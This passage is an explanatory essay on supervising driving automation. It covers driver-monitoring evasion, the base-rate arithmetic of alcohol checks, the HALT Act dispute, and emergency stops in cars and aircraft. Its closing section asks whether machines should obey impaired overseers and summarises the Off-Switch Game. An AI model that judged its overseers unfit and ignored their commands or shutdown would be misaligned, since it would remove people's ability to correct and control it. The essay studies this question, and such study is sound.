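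IIHS also compared crash records for Nissans and BMWs that had Level 2 systems with those for similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. It found no lower crash rate for the Level 2 cars and concluded that Level 2 is mainly a convenience. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems with better cameras. Without evidence that newer systems reduce crashes, manufacturers can't argue that the automation is safe enough to make up for a poor supervisor.

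### How drivers learn to satisfy the monitor

Drivers adapt to whatever the system measures. When a reminder appears, they learn to nudge the wheel if the system measures torque, or to glance up if it measures gaze. Most can form these habits without meaning to deceive the system, because the reminder stops as soon as they respond, which reinforces the behavior.

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied people using Level 2 systems on real roads. With a system that required hands on the wheel, drivers received a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 miles an hour. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy, who chairs NTSB, calls the results "extremely concerning" and says the drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities. She avoids using the lane-centring feature in her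 own car because she knows she would get distracted.

Some people defeat the sensor on purpose, for example with a weight on the wheel. Holding a phone in line with the road, as the driver in Philadelphia seems to have done, may be deliberate or just the most comfortable way to read it. The NTSB took it as a sign that she wanted to avoid alerts, but the picture alone can't establish that.

Drivers' beliefs about the car also matter. In an IIHS survey, the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 system as self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent, depending on the manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more activities unrelated to driving while behind the wheel. NTSB therefore prefers designs that keep the driver involved, such as steering shared between the driver and the car. In one study, people using such a system steered less precisely but paid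 more attention. Shared steering might help a bored driver, but it would leave a drunk driver partly in control of the car.

### What attention reveals about fitness

A monitor is most informative about a driver's fitness when it raises an alarm. A driver whose eyes stay closed for several seconds, or who ignores a message, a chime and a vibration in turn, is probably asleep, ill or very drunk. A camera can detect this at any point in a trip, whereas a breath test at the start would miss a driver who later fell asleep or had a seizure.

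Tesla's cabin camera seems to miss even easy cases, judging by videos NBC News found of apparently sleeping drivers. Sunglasses, a lowered head or an older car without camera monitoring could explain some of these misses.

The absence of an alert is much weaker evidence of a driver's condition than an alert is. The driver may be fit and attentive, may be drunk and looking forward, or may have learned when to look up. A response to an alert is not much better evidence. The woman in Philadelphia had a BAC of perhaps 0.14 or more, and the system recorded her eyes back on the road within three seconds of its warning. Looking up on cue is a simple, practised action, much like the button press that Tomzig and colleagues' groggy drivers made promptly before making more errors. Supervising also requires the driver to understand an unexpected scene and choose what to do, and responding to an alert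 requires neither.

Automation also removes some of the best evidence of impairment, because a drunk or sleepy driver's car no longer weaves once it steers itself. That leaves the driver's face, where a camera would have to distinguish impairment from a sober person being bored, squinting or looking down.

Researchers may be able to train software to detect drunkenness or tiredness with a driver-monitoring camera, by combining eyelid closure with patterns of gaze over several minutes. This would be a fitness check, and it would need its own tests on people who are drunk or short of sleep, because a good score for catching phone use would not show that it works.

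## How accurate a fitness check has to be

An engineer might report that a camera trained to recognise drunkenness gives the right answer 99 times out of 100. To decide whether to act on the result, a carmaker also needs to know how many of the people being checked are drunk and what the car does to those it flags.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A fitness check gives a false alarm when it flags a fit person, and it misses when it passes an unfit one. The false-alarm rate f is the share of fit people it flags, and the miss rate m is the share of unfit people it passes. A check that is "99.9 per cent accurate both ways" has a rate of 0.1 per cent for each. The base rate p is the share of all checked trips on which the driver is unfit. The share of flags that are right is then

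p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

The numerator counts the unfit people the check catches, and the denominator counts everyone it flags.

NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), gives figures for alcohol. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, the base rate of alcohol-impaired driving is about 0.06 per cent of trips, or 1 in 1,800.

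If a check on every trip were 99.9 per cent accurate for both drunk and sober people, it would miss about 127,000 of the 127 million drunk trips. It would also flag 0.1 per cent of the sober trips, or about 227 million, so only about 36 per cent of the trips it flagged would be drunk ones. Someone who made 1,000 sober trips a year could expect one of them to be flagged.

NHTSA gives a much lower figure. It says 99.9 per cent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting misses as well as false alarms, but it shows no working. It may have counted only newly built cars, since the rule would cover only those. If they made 5 per cent of all trips, they would produce about 11 million false alarms. NHTSA may also have meant something different by accuracy. For a check on every trip in every car, though, "tens of millions" is too low by a factor of at least two,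 and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* repeats the figure without comment.

At 95 per cent accuracy, the check would flag more than 11 billion sober trips a year, and about 1 per cent of its flags would be right. The table gives the results per million trips, with a base rate of 5 per cent for comparison.

| Base rate | Accuracy both ways | Drunk trips caught | Drunk trips missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
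|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 99.9% | 559 | 1 | 999 | 36% |
| 0.06% | 95% | 532 | 28 | 49,972 | 1% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 49,950 | 50 | 950 | 98% |
| 5% | 95% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 47,500 | 50% |

The number of drunk trips is the least reliable input, because it comes from people's own reports of drunk driving in a survey. If the true number were ten times higher, 85 per cent of the flags from a check with 99.9 per cent accuracy would be correct.

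### Getting more out of an imperfect check

A flag from the same sensor is far more likely to be right where impairment is common, so a car could check only late at night, or only when someone switches on the automation. In the invented example where drivers use automation mainly when impaired, 8.4 per cent of automated trips had an impaired driver. At that rate, about 64 per cent of flags from a 95 per cent accurate check would be right. However, checking only at night would miss drivers who are impaired during the day, such as those who drink at lunch.

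Repeating the test also helps, if the errors are independent. Requiring two flags in a row from a 99.9 per cent accurate check would cut the false alarms from 227 million to about 227,000, while the misses would only double. But the same error often recurs. If a drunk passenger's breath reaches the sensor, it will probably still be there a minute later. If half of the false alarms had a lasting cause like this, about 113 million would remain, and only 53 per cent of double flags would be correct. A different kind of test is therefore a better second check than the same test again.

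### When to act on a flag

Let q be the share of flags that are right, H the average harm that a response prevents when the driver really is drunk, and C the average cost of that response to a sober driver. Ignoring a flag has an expected harm of qH, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − q)C. The car should act when

qH > (1 − q)C

NHTSA's data allow a rough estimate of H. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver at or above 0.08, and the agency puts the social cost of the deaths that alcohol caused at about $165 billion. That is about $1,300 for each of the 127 million episodes. The figure combines data from two years and leaves out injuries.

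Suppose that blocking a trip costs a sober driver an average of $100 in taxi fares and lost time. When the 99.9 per cent accurate check flags a driver, ignoring the flag has an expected harm of about $470 and blocking the trip has an expected cost of $64, so the car should not start. With the 95 per cent accurate check, the expected harm of ignoring a flag falls to $14 and the expected cost of blocking the trip rises to $99, so the car should start despite the flag.

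Substituting the formula for q into the rule gives the highest tolerable false-alarm rate:

f < (1 − m) × p / (1 − p) × H / C

If the check misses almost nobody who is unfit, it does more good than harm as long as its false-alarm rate is below about 0.7 per cent when a false alarm costs $100, or about 0.07 per cent when it costs $1,000. At $100, the check could be well short of 99.9 per cent accurate and still be worth using.

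This is more favourable to the technology than NHTSA is, and it may be too favourable. The $1,300 is an average over all drunk trips, including those of people far above the limit, while many of a sensor's mistakes involve people close to it, who are less dangerous. A blocked driver may borrow another car. An average of $100 may also understate the harm of stranding someone fleeing a wildfire or taking a child to hospital. Drivers who are wrongly blocked once a year will look for ways to disable the check.

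A milder response lowers both H and C. A chime might persuade only 1 drunk driver in 50 to stay put, which prevents about $26 of harm per drunk trip, but it causes a sober driver perhaps 10 cents' worth of annoyance. Even if only 1 per cent of flags are right, the chime prevents an average of about 26 cents of harm per flag, which outweighs the 10 cents of annoyance. A weak check can therefore justify a warning or a request for a better test, and the better test can determine whether the car moves.

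NHTSA thinks that preventing a car from setting off is probably effective, but warns that stopping one in its lane could have "significant unintended consequences". A check that is accurate enough to justify keeping a car parked may therefore not be accurate enough to justify stopping it once it is moving.

### Breath, touch and camera sensors

Since 2008 NHTSA has worked with the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, a non-profit, on the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS). The programme is developing two sensors that carmakers could license. The breath sensor shines infrared light through a sample of air and measures how much of the light is absorbed by alcohol. It also measures carbon dioxide, which indicates how much the cabin air has diluted the driver's breath. The touch sensor shines light into the skin, for example through a fingertip on the start button, and estimates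 the alcohol in the tissue from the light that comes back.

The programme set a very demanding standard because the sensors would have to work "many millions of times a day" with few errors. An older NHTSA progress report gives the precision target as 0.0003 per cent breath alcohol. If a sensor's errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, it would flag someone at 0.079 as being at or above 0.08 about once in 2,300 tests. With errors ten times larger, it would flag the same person more than a third of the time. Random error alone would not make either sensor read 0.08 for someone at zero.

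Applying one false-alarm rate to all 227 billion trips probably overestimates how many false alarms a good breath sensor would give, since most drivers have drunk no alcohol. Its errors would come mainly from people near the limit and from stray alcohol in the cabin. The errors that NHTSA calls unacceptably high are those "around the legal limit".

The calculation applies better to camera systems, because they estimate drunkenness from glances, facial features and the movement of the car, and a sober person can look or drive like a drunk one. In an older study, NHTSA tested software that classified drivers by how they drove. After about eight minutes of driving, it identified whether they were at or above a blood alcohol level of 0.08 with 73 to 86 per cent accuracy. At 86 per cent accuracy, about 1 flag in 290 would be correct if the software checked every trip.

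None of these sensors is ready to lock a car. By February 2026 several states had put breath sensors in government vehicles, but these were "directed" versions, which the driver has to blow towards. NHTSA knew of no production car that could measure alcohol at the legal limit without any action by the driver. It also knew of no technology whose maker claimed accuracy close to 99.9 per cent. Consumer Reports mentions that a few makers of camera systems say their products can already detect intoxication, and that several Japanese models will have the feature.

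Price is a smaller obstacle. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from Mothers Against Drunk Driving puts the initial cost of the DADSS breath system at $150 to $200 per car, and the cost of a software upgrade for an existing camera as low as a few dollars.

In *Advanced Impaired Driving Technology*, its January 2024 request for public comment, NHTSA also raised the difficulty of telling alcohol, drowsiness and distraction apart. A camera that flags an exhausted sober driver has made a mistake under a drunk-driving law, but not if it is meant to check whether the driver is fit to supervise a car. For that purpose, a breath sensor that passes the same driver is wrong. Counting every kind of unfitness would also raise the base rate, so a larger share of the camera's flags would be right.

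### Section 24220

In Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, Congress ordered a national standard for this technology. Supporters call the section the HALT Drunk Driving Act. It requires new passenger cars to detect passively either that the driver may be impaired or that their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, and then to "prevent or limit" the car's operation. A chime alone would not be enough, although "limit" might allow a cap on speed. The law therefore rules out the mildest responses, which are the ones that would be acceptable even with an inaccurate check.

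NHTSA had three years to issue the rule and missed the deadline in November 2024. The law allows up to three more years, until 15 November 2027, if a standard cannot yet meet the general legal requirements for vehicle safety rules. One of these is an objective test, so that a manufacturer knows in advance whether its car will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it has no production cars with alcohol sensors to develop the test on. Its February report gives no date for proposing a rule.

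Opponents in Congress have tried to repeal the requirement and to defund it. On 22 January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky to defund the requirement, according to Hoodline's *D.C. pushes car kill switch plan* (2026). The Dallas Observer reports that 57 Republicans voted to keep the requirement. In April, Roy's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (2026) proposed repealing it. In May the House transportation committee voted 37 to 27 against another repeal, proposed by Representative Perry. Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250* notes that Perry intended to offer it again when the full House debated the bill. That debate had not happened by early November, according to Davis's *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026).

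The opponents won one vote in June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to block money for the rule in next year's transportation budget. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reported that the committee also approved the whole bill by 34 to 27. The bill was still waiting for a full House vote in July, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9170 (119th) Bill Overview*.

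Section 24220 remains law, but *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reported that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule as of late October. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. That probably makes repeal less likely, since nearly all of them voted to keep the requirement, but it won't make the sensors more accurate.

### The dispute over delay

NTSB has pressed for the technology since it investigated a crash on New Year's Day 2021 that killed nine people, seven of them children. In December 2023 NTSB still classed NHTSA's response to its recommendation as "unacceptable", and Homendy said solutions were available "TODAY". NHTSA says they are not. Both can be partly right, because a device good enough to warn a driver, or to test one who agrees to blow into it, may not be good enough to use as a lock on every car in the country.

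Victims' groups emphasise the deaths. MADD (2026) cites an IIHS estimate that the law will save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented. Consumer Reports puts the number of people killed in drunk-driving crashes in 2024 at 11,904, so saving that many would require almost every car to have the technology and the technology to miss very few drunk drivers. The argument about delay doesn't depend on the exact number. Old cars leave the road slowly, so a year's delay causes few extra deaths at first, but it also pushes back every later gain by a year. If the technology would have worked, the extra deaths eventually add up to the number the law would prevent in a year when fully implemented.

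Massie's main objection is to false alarms. ArcaMax reported that in the House debate he imagined a car that detects its driver swerving in a snowstorm, disables itself and leaves them at the roadside. "How do you appeal your sentence", he asked, once the car has judged you incapable of driving? A second test of a different kind would be a reasonable answer. Swerving in snow is poor evidence of drunkenness, so the threshold rule would not allow a car to strand someone because of it.

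The other complaint is about privacy. Roy objects to the government requiring data collection in every car, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida compared the mandate to Orwell's *1984*, according to FOX 21's *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?*. Many opponents call the technology a "kill switch" that would let the government turn off people's cars. MADD replies that the law authorises no remote shutdown, tracking or sharing of data. Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready*, though critical of the mandate, also finds that opponents have overstated this danger.

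Carmakers are a more realistic worry than the government. A law that doesn't authorise the sale of data doesn't necessarily forbid it. Consumer Reports notes that carmakers have already sold driving data without their customers' knowledge, and that some drivers' insurance premiums rose as a result. It wants the sensors to work only inside the car and send nothing to anyone. A rule could require that, and if the check stored only "pass" or "fail", and only until the end of the trip, little data could leak.

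### Ignition interlocks

Massie would rather put ignition interlocks in the cars of convicted drunk drivers, according to Reason's *All new cars could have mandatory surveillance tech* (2026). An interlock is a breath tester that keeps the car from starting if the driver's reading is too high.

NHTSA calls interlocks proven for this group, and the research supports it. In *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*, Elder and colleagues (2011) reviewed 15 studies. While drivers had an interlock, their re-arrest rate was a median of 67 per cent lower than that of comparable offenders without one. The difference disappeared after the device was removed, which suggests that interlocks block drunk trips without changing habits. Kaufman and Wiebe (2016) found 15 per cent fewer alcohol-related crash deaths in states that required interlocks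 for everyone convicted than in states with weaker rules. This is weaker evidence, because the states may also differ in policing or in how much people drink.

These results do not apply to all drivers. Convicted drunk drivers are more likely than others to drive drunk, so a larger share of the flags are correct. A court can also reasonably require them to blow into a tube, wait, and tolerate occasional false alarms as a condition of driving. Section 24220 covers people who have done nothing wrong and requires a check that works without any action from the driver, which is harder to build than an interlock.

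Interlocks for convicted drivers can't replace a general check either, because they don't cover drivers the police have never caught. Most of the 127 million drunk trips a year go unpunished. An interlock also measures only alcohol, so a driver who has been awake for 24 hours can pass it, start the car and switch on the automation.

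## What the system should do when the overseer is unfit

A fitness check only produces a reading, so the manufacturer has to decide in advance how the car will respond, and each possible response can fail.

| Response | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Refuse to start | A false alarm strands a sober driver, and a drunk one may borrow another car |
| Warn the driver | The driver ignores the warning or is too impaired to act on it |
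| Limit speed or switch off some functions | The driver is still unfit, and a slow car is a hazard in fast traffic |
| Pull over and stop | The car may stop in a live lane, or hit someone on its way to the roadside |
| Pass supervision to another person | That person may be busy, slow to respond or unfit too |
| Carry on without needing anyone | The car may meet a situation it can't handle |

### Before and after the car moves

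A parked car is already in a safe state, so if a check before the trip finds the driver unfit, the car can stay parked. NHTSA points out that responses "become more challenging" once the car is moving. The agency is also studying the mildest option, a dashboard light to alert drivers that the car has detected alcohol impairment.

A draft Euro NCAP test protocol distinguishes between impairment present from the start of the journey, for example from drugs, and impairment that builds up, typically sleepiness. It has another category for drivers who become unresponsive, probably from sudden sickness or extreme fatigue. The sensible response depends on the type of impairment. A check before the trip can stop someone who is already drunk. A driver who is getting sleepy can still follow directions to a rest area, but if the driver is unconscious, the car has to act alone.

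When a Level 2 driving system reaches its limits, it leaves the driving to the person in the seat, which is the wrong default if that person is unfit to drive. A car that detects a drunk driver should not hand them the steering. It may have to keep the automation running until it can stop safely, even if it would never have let that driver turn it on.

Limiting speed can help in the meantime. The NTSB concluded that had the Ford in Philadelphia been travelling at 45 miles an hour instead of 72, its collision warning and automatic brakes would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour, even at night. Between 62 and 90, the brakes only have to activate. Capping an impaired driver's speed at 60 would therefore keep the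 car within the range where it must avoid the collision, without making it an obstacle on most motorways.

Even late braking can make serious or fatal injury much less likely. In an NTSB example, a car travelling at 74 miles an hour brakes hard 146 feet from a stationary vehicle and hits it at about 39. According to a study the NTSB cites, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 per cent at 74 miles an hour and below 1 per cent at 39.

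### Stopping in a live lane

The simplest way for a moving car to end a trip is to brake to a stop in its lane. The two Ford crashes show the danger of this, because the Fords hit vehicles that were stopped in live lanes. The Honda in San Antonio probably had its tail lights on and its hazard lights flashing. A driver ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time to miss it, but the Ford's driver was looking at a screen.

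When a car stops in its lane to protect an unconscious driver, the automation in an approaching car may be designed not to brake for it. Above 65 miles an hour, the Ford Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous.

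*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two drivers who died in October 2025 when other vehicles struck their stationary Teslas. One car had stopped in the centre lane of a Florida interstate at night, and the other on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) matches the Arizona crash to a report in which Tesla listed the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as zero. Tesla blacked out the crash narratives and software versions in its reports on both crashes. The cars may have stopped because their drivers had become unresponsive, because of a fault, or because of something the drivers did.

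Whether the car should stop in its lane or continue to the next exit depends on how long each would last. Suppose each minute of driving with an unconscious driver is five times as dangerous as a minute standing in the lane with the hazard lights on. If the next exit is two minutes away and the police would need 15 minutes to reach a stopped car, continuing carries two-thirds of the risk of stopping (5 × 2 = 10, against 15). If the exit is ten minutes away, stopping is safer. Stopping is also safer if the automation is failing, because each minute of driving is then much more dangerous.

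Pulling over is harder than stopping, because the car has to find a shoulder, change lanes and check that the space is clear. Some Volkswagens can move across to the slow lane before they stop. The manoeuvre can go wrong, as it did in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, without detecting that she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

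### How current cars treat a driver who does not respond

The IIHS ratings of Level 2 systems include a test of what happens when the driver ignores the car's reminders. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the car should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within 10 seconds of detecting that the driver is not watching the road or not ready to steer. Before 20 seconds have passed, it should add a third kind or begin to slow down. IIHS wants every car to begin slowing within 35 seconds, by which time a car at 108 kilometres an hour has travelled more than a kilometre.

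For full marks, the car must also notify someone who can help, and IIHS wants the automation to stay "off limits for remainder of drive". When IIHS tested 14 systems on cars from model years 2021 to 2024, only General Motors' Super Cruise took all three steps. Five systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and FSD, took two of the steps and earned an "acceptable" rating for emergency procedures. Ford's two systems had good reminders but took only one of the steps. IIHS rated three systems, from Genesis and Lexus, "poor".

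A car can respond well to an emergency and still be bad at detecting one. IIHS rated Super Cruise "good" for emergency procedures but "poor" for driver monitoring. IIHS's requirements include stopping the car but do not mention getting it off the road. They also require the driver to start or confirm any automated lane change, which an unconscious driver can't do, so a carmaker that wants its cars to reach the shoulder would need an exception for emergencies.

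Drivers who respond to the reminders never reach the emergency stage, no matter how drunk they are. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study of 14 people new to partial automation who used Autopilot for a month. The researchers counted first reminders, slowdowns and lockouts. A driver who learns to nudge the wheel at the first reminder can avoid the slowdowns and lockouts.

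Fewer reminders would also make unresponsive drivers harder to find, because each reminder tests whether the driver can still respond. When Topka wrote to Tesla about its messages to drowsy drivers, she also raised the company's public statements that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and bring fewer "nags".

### The lockout problem

Losing the automation for the rest of the drive is a reasonable penalty for a sober driver who has been reading a phone, because that driver can steer. A drunk driver who loses it may keep driving by hand, without the lane centring that was keeping the car straight. The same can happen at the start of a trip if a car blocks the automation for a drunk driver but leaves the pedals and steering wheel working.

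The manufacturer can reduce this risk by locking out only the features that take over the driving and leaving automatic braking and lane-departure warnings on. There is also better evidence for the features that stay on. According to IIHS, its sister organisation's studies of insurance claims have found that features that warn or intervene in an emergency reduce the frequency of claims.

Stopping the whole car from moving is a more complete solution, but it requires a more accurate check. The case for blocking the car is much stronger once it is parked somewhere safe after an emergency stop, because the driver has already ignored several alerts, which few fit people do. The car could require a breath test or a call with an operator before it moves again. The present lockout may achieve much less because it lasts for only one drive. If parking and setting off again counts as a new drive, a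 drunk driver can end the lockout in a minute.

### The harm-reduction argument

Some people would keep automation available to drunk drivers because the alternative is a drunk person driving by hand. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some people will drive drunk whether or not their car has automation.
2. Automation lowers the risk of each of those trips.
3. Automation should therefore stay available to drunk drivers.

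The first premise is plainly true. The interlock studies support it, since offenders' re-arrest rates were no longer lower after the device was removed. The second is plausible, because lane centring does part of the steering that alcohol impairs. But even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because automation may also lead people who would otherwise have taken a taxi to drive drunk.

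Let D be the number of impaired trips people would make without automation, and E the number of extra impaired trips they make because it is available. Let u be the average harm from an unassisted trip and a the average harm from an assisted one. Without automation, the total harm is D × u. If every impaired driver uses the automation, it becomes (D + E) × a. Total harm falls only when

a / u < D / (D + E)

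Suppose automation raises the number of impaired trips from 100 to 125. The right-hand side is then 0.8, so the automation has to cut the harm per trip by more than a fifth to reduce total harm. If it halves the harm per trip but the number of impaired trips doubles, total harm stays the same.

The condition becomes stricter if some drunk drivers don't use the automation. If only a share s of the original D trips switch to it, D × (1 − s) trips stay as dangerous as before, and the condition becomes

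a / u < sD / (sD + E)

If half of the 100 original trips switch and there are 25 extra trips, the right-hand side falls from 0.8 to about 0.67, so the automation has to cut the risk by more than a third.

The first version of the rule also applies to lockouts. If a car refuses automation to everyone who is drunk, D of the D + E drivers will drive by hand and the rest will not drive. The lockout therefore reduces harm only if the share who drive by hand is smaller than a / u. If automation halves the risk, for example, that share must be less than half.

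The rule is based on total harm, regardless of who suffers it. Automation could save some drunk drivers who would have driven anyway and kill an equal number of strangers on the extra trips it encourages. Someone who cares about that difference could reasonably demand that automation reduce total harm, not just avoid increasing it.

### What researchers have measured

The survey estimate of 127 million drunk trips a year gives only a rough idea of D, because it doesn't separate cars with automation from cars without it. Nobody appears to have measured E, or the ratio a / u for impaired drivers.

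If the ratio is close to 1, as the IIHS crash comparisons suggest for drivers in general, even a few extra trips make automation harmful. Automation could help drunk drivers more than sober ones, because they are worse at keeping their lane, or help them less, because they are worse at stepping in when the system fails. The Philadelphia crash is an example of the second possibility, since neither the car nor its driver braked.

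Measuring the ratio would take a lot of data. The national totals imply roughly one death per 10,000 impaired trips. If automation halved that risk, 100,000 assisted drunk trips would lead to about five deaths instead of ten, a difference that could be due to chance. Several hundred thousand trips might be enough, provided that researchers knew which drivers were drunk and could adjust for route and time of day. Less serious crashes are more common, so researchers could detect a change in them sooner, but they may not fall in proportion to deaths.

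### The NTSB's objection

In its report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB says partial automation "should not be relied on to compensate" for the attention that fatigued, distracted or impaired drivers lack. It considers such drivers a danger whether they drive by hand or with the automation on.

This is a sound objection to treating automation as permission to drive, which is what raises E. The same objection applies to Tesla's messages to drowsy drivers. It doesn't refute the second premise, because a trip can be dangerous in both modes and still be less dangerous in one.

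In comments on the proposed federal rule, NTSB asked NHTSA to work out how lane keeping, automatic braking and adaptive cruise control could lower the risk of a crash after the car has detected impairment. This is compatible with NTSB's warning if the car uses the automation to end the trip. A drunk person who wants to get home gains little from a car that will take them only as far as the next safe place to stop, so such a system should prompt few extra trips. It would still protect people who were going to drive anyway.

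The case for letting a Level 2 system take a drunk driver all the way home is weak for now, because it depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. There is a much better case for using the system to reach a safe stop.

### Driverless taxis and remote staff

A driverless taxi does not need a fit person in the vehicle. The passenger may be drunk or asleep, so the automation has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Whether the law could still treat a passenger as the driver depends on the controls within reach. Driverless taxis can also reduce drunk driving by giving people another way home.

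People still help driverless cars from a distance. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which someone gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, in which someone steers or brakes it. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, relies mainly on remote assistance. For example, a worker may confirm that a lane is closed, but the car still does the driving.

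The company knows who these workers are and when their shifts begin, so it can limit their hours and test them for alcohol. The passenger doesn't know these things and has to trust the company or its regulator.

Remote staff can't simply replace the driver of a Level 2 car. If a worker needs ten seconds to open the video, understand the scene and respond, a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 300 metres in that time. To replace the driver, someone would have to watch the car all the time, over a connection that never dropped. Remote supervision works as a fallback only if the car can keep itself safe until the worker responds.

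It also depends on having enough staff. Suppose each car needs a minute of help every five hours. One worker with 100 cars would be busy only a third of the time, but if half the cars needed help at once, the last would wait 49 minutes. Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Its cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

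### Aircraft that land or pull up by themselves

An aircraft can't stop and wait for help, so an emergency system has to keep flying it. Garmin Autoland, a system mainly for small aircraft, chooses an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control and lands. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot seems incapacitated. The button is a clever design because an untrained passenger has to notice that the pilot is unfit but doesn't have to fly.

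King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The system engaged automatically, chose an airport near Denver and announced over the radio "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes.

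The pilots were in fact conscious and decided to leave the system on. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. Autoland is also all-or-nothing, so switching it off would have left them to do everything themselves. According to the operator's chief executive, they monitored it and were ready to take over.

The landing shows that the system can work in bad conditions, but two apparently fit people were overseeing it, so it did not test the case that matters most, in which nobody on board could correct a mistake. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported in October that it was still the only recorded real-world activation. One success is encouraging, but a system that failed one time in three would still have a two-in-three chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

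The system sent the false radio message because it inferred the pilots' condition from the cabin pressure. The inference was wrong, but acting on it was sensible because thin air could soon have made it true. The pilots on Helios Flight 522 became confused, and a system that reacts to the pressure itself doesn't have to wait for that to happen.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in fighter jets needs no information about the pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. Defence Blog says it protects the pilot "whether the pilot is distracted, task-saturated, incapacitated, or unconscious". Because it acts only at the last moment, it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying properly.

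In January and July 2020, two F-16 pilots lost consciousness over Nevada because of high g-forces, and Popular Science reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system saved both. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, probably an earlier count. The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. If so, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

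After the pull-up, the system returns control to the same pilot, and nobody checks whether that pilot is fit. This usually works because unconsciousness from g-forces passes within seconds, although some confusion can follow. Automatic braking, the nearest equivalent in a car, can prevent a collision, but a drunk driver would still be drunk afterwards, and the rest of the trip would still be unsafe.

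Autoland can continue until the aircraft is on the ground, so it doesn't need the pilot to recover. But a pilot can switch it off, and Auto GCAS has an override too. These controls exist in case the software is wrong, but a pilot who is too confused to judge whether it is wrong can also use them.

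## Whether an impaired overseer's commands should be obeyed

An impaired person can still give a machine orders, as when a confused pilot switches off an emergency landing system, a drunk passenger tells a car to stop, or a diabetic with low blood sugar tells an insulin pump to deliver more. Engineers could build machines that ignore such orders, but a machine is harder to control if it is allowed to ignore its overseer whenever it judges that person unfit.

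### Safeguard and authority

An overseer is usually both a safeguard, who catches the system's faults, and an authority, who decides what it should do, such as where a car goes and whether it makes the trip. Some people have only one of these roles. A taxi passenger chooses the destination but isn't there to catch the driver's mistakes. A remote worker who confirms to a driverless car that a lane is closed is a safeguard but doesn't decide where the passenger goes.

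Impairment makes human oversight a weaker safeguard, because a drunk person misses faults. How it affects the overseer's authority depends on the order. "Take me home" mostly expresses a wish, and a drunk passenger still has the right to go home. "Overtake that lorry" also implies that the road ahead is clear, which a drunk person is bad at judging. Alcohol can distort wishes too. A drunk owner may want to take the wheel and be horrified by the idea the next morning.

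### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine has reason to let a person overrule it. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action but isn't certain of U, the action's value to the human. The robot can act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields zero; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.

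If the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because the human allows good actions and blocks bad ones. This holds even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good, because the model has no penalty for waiting.

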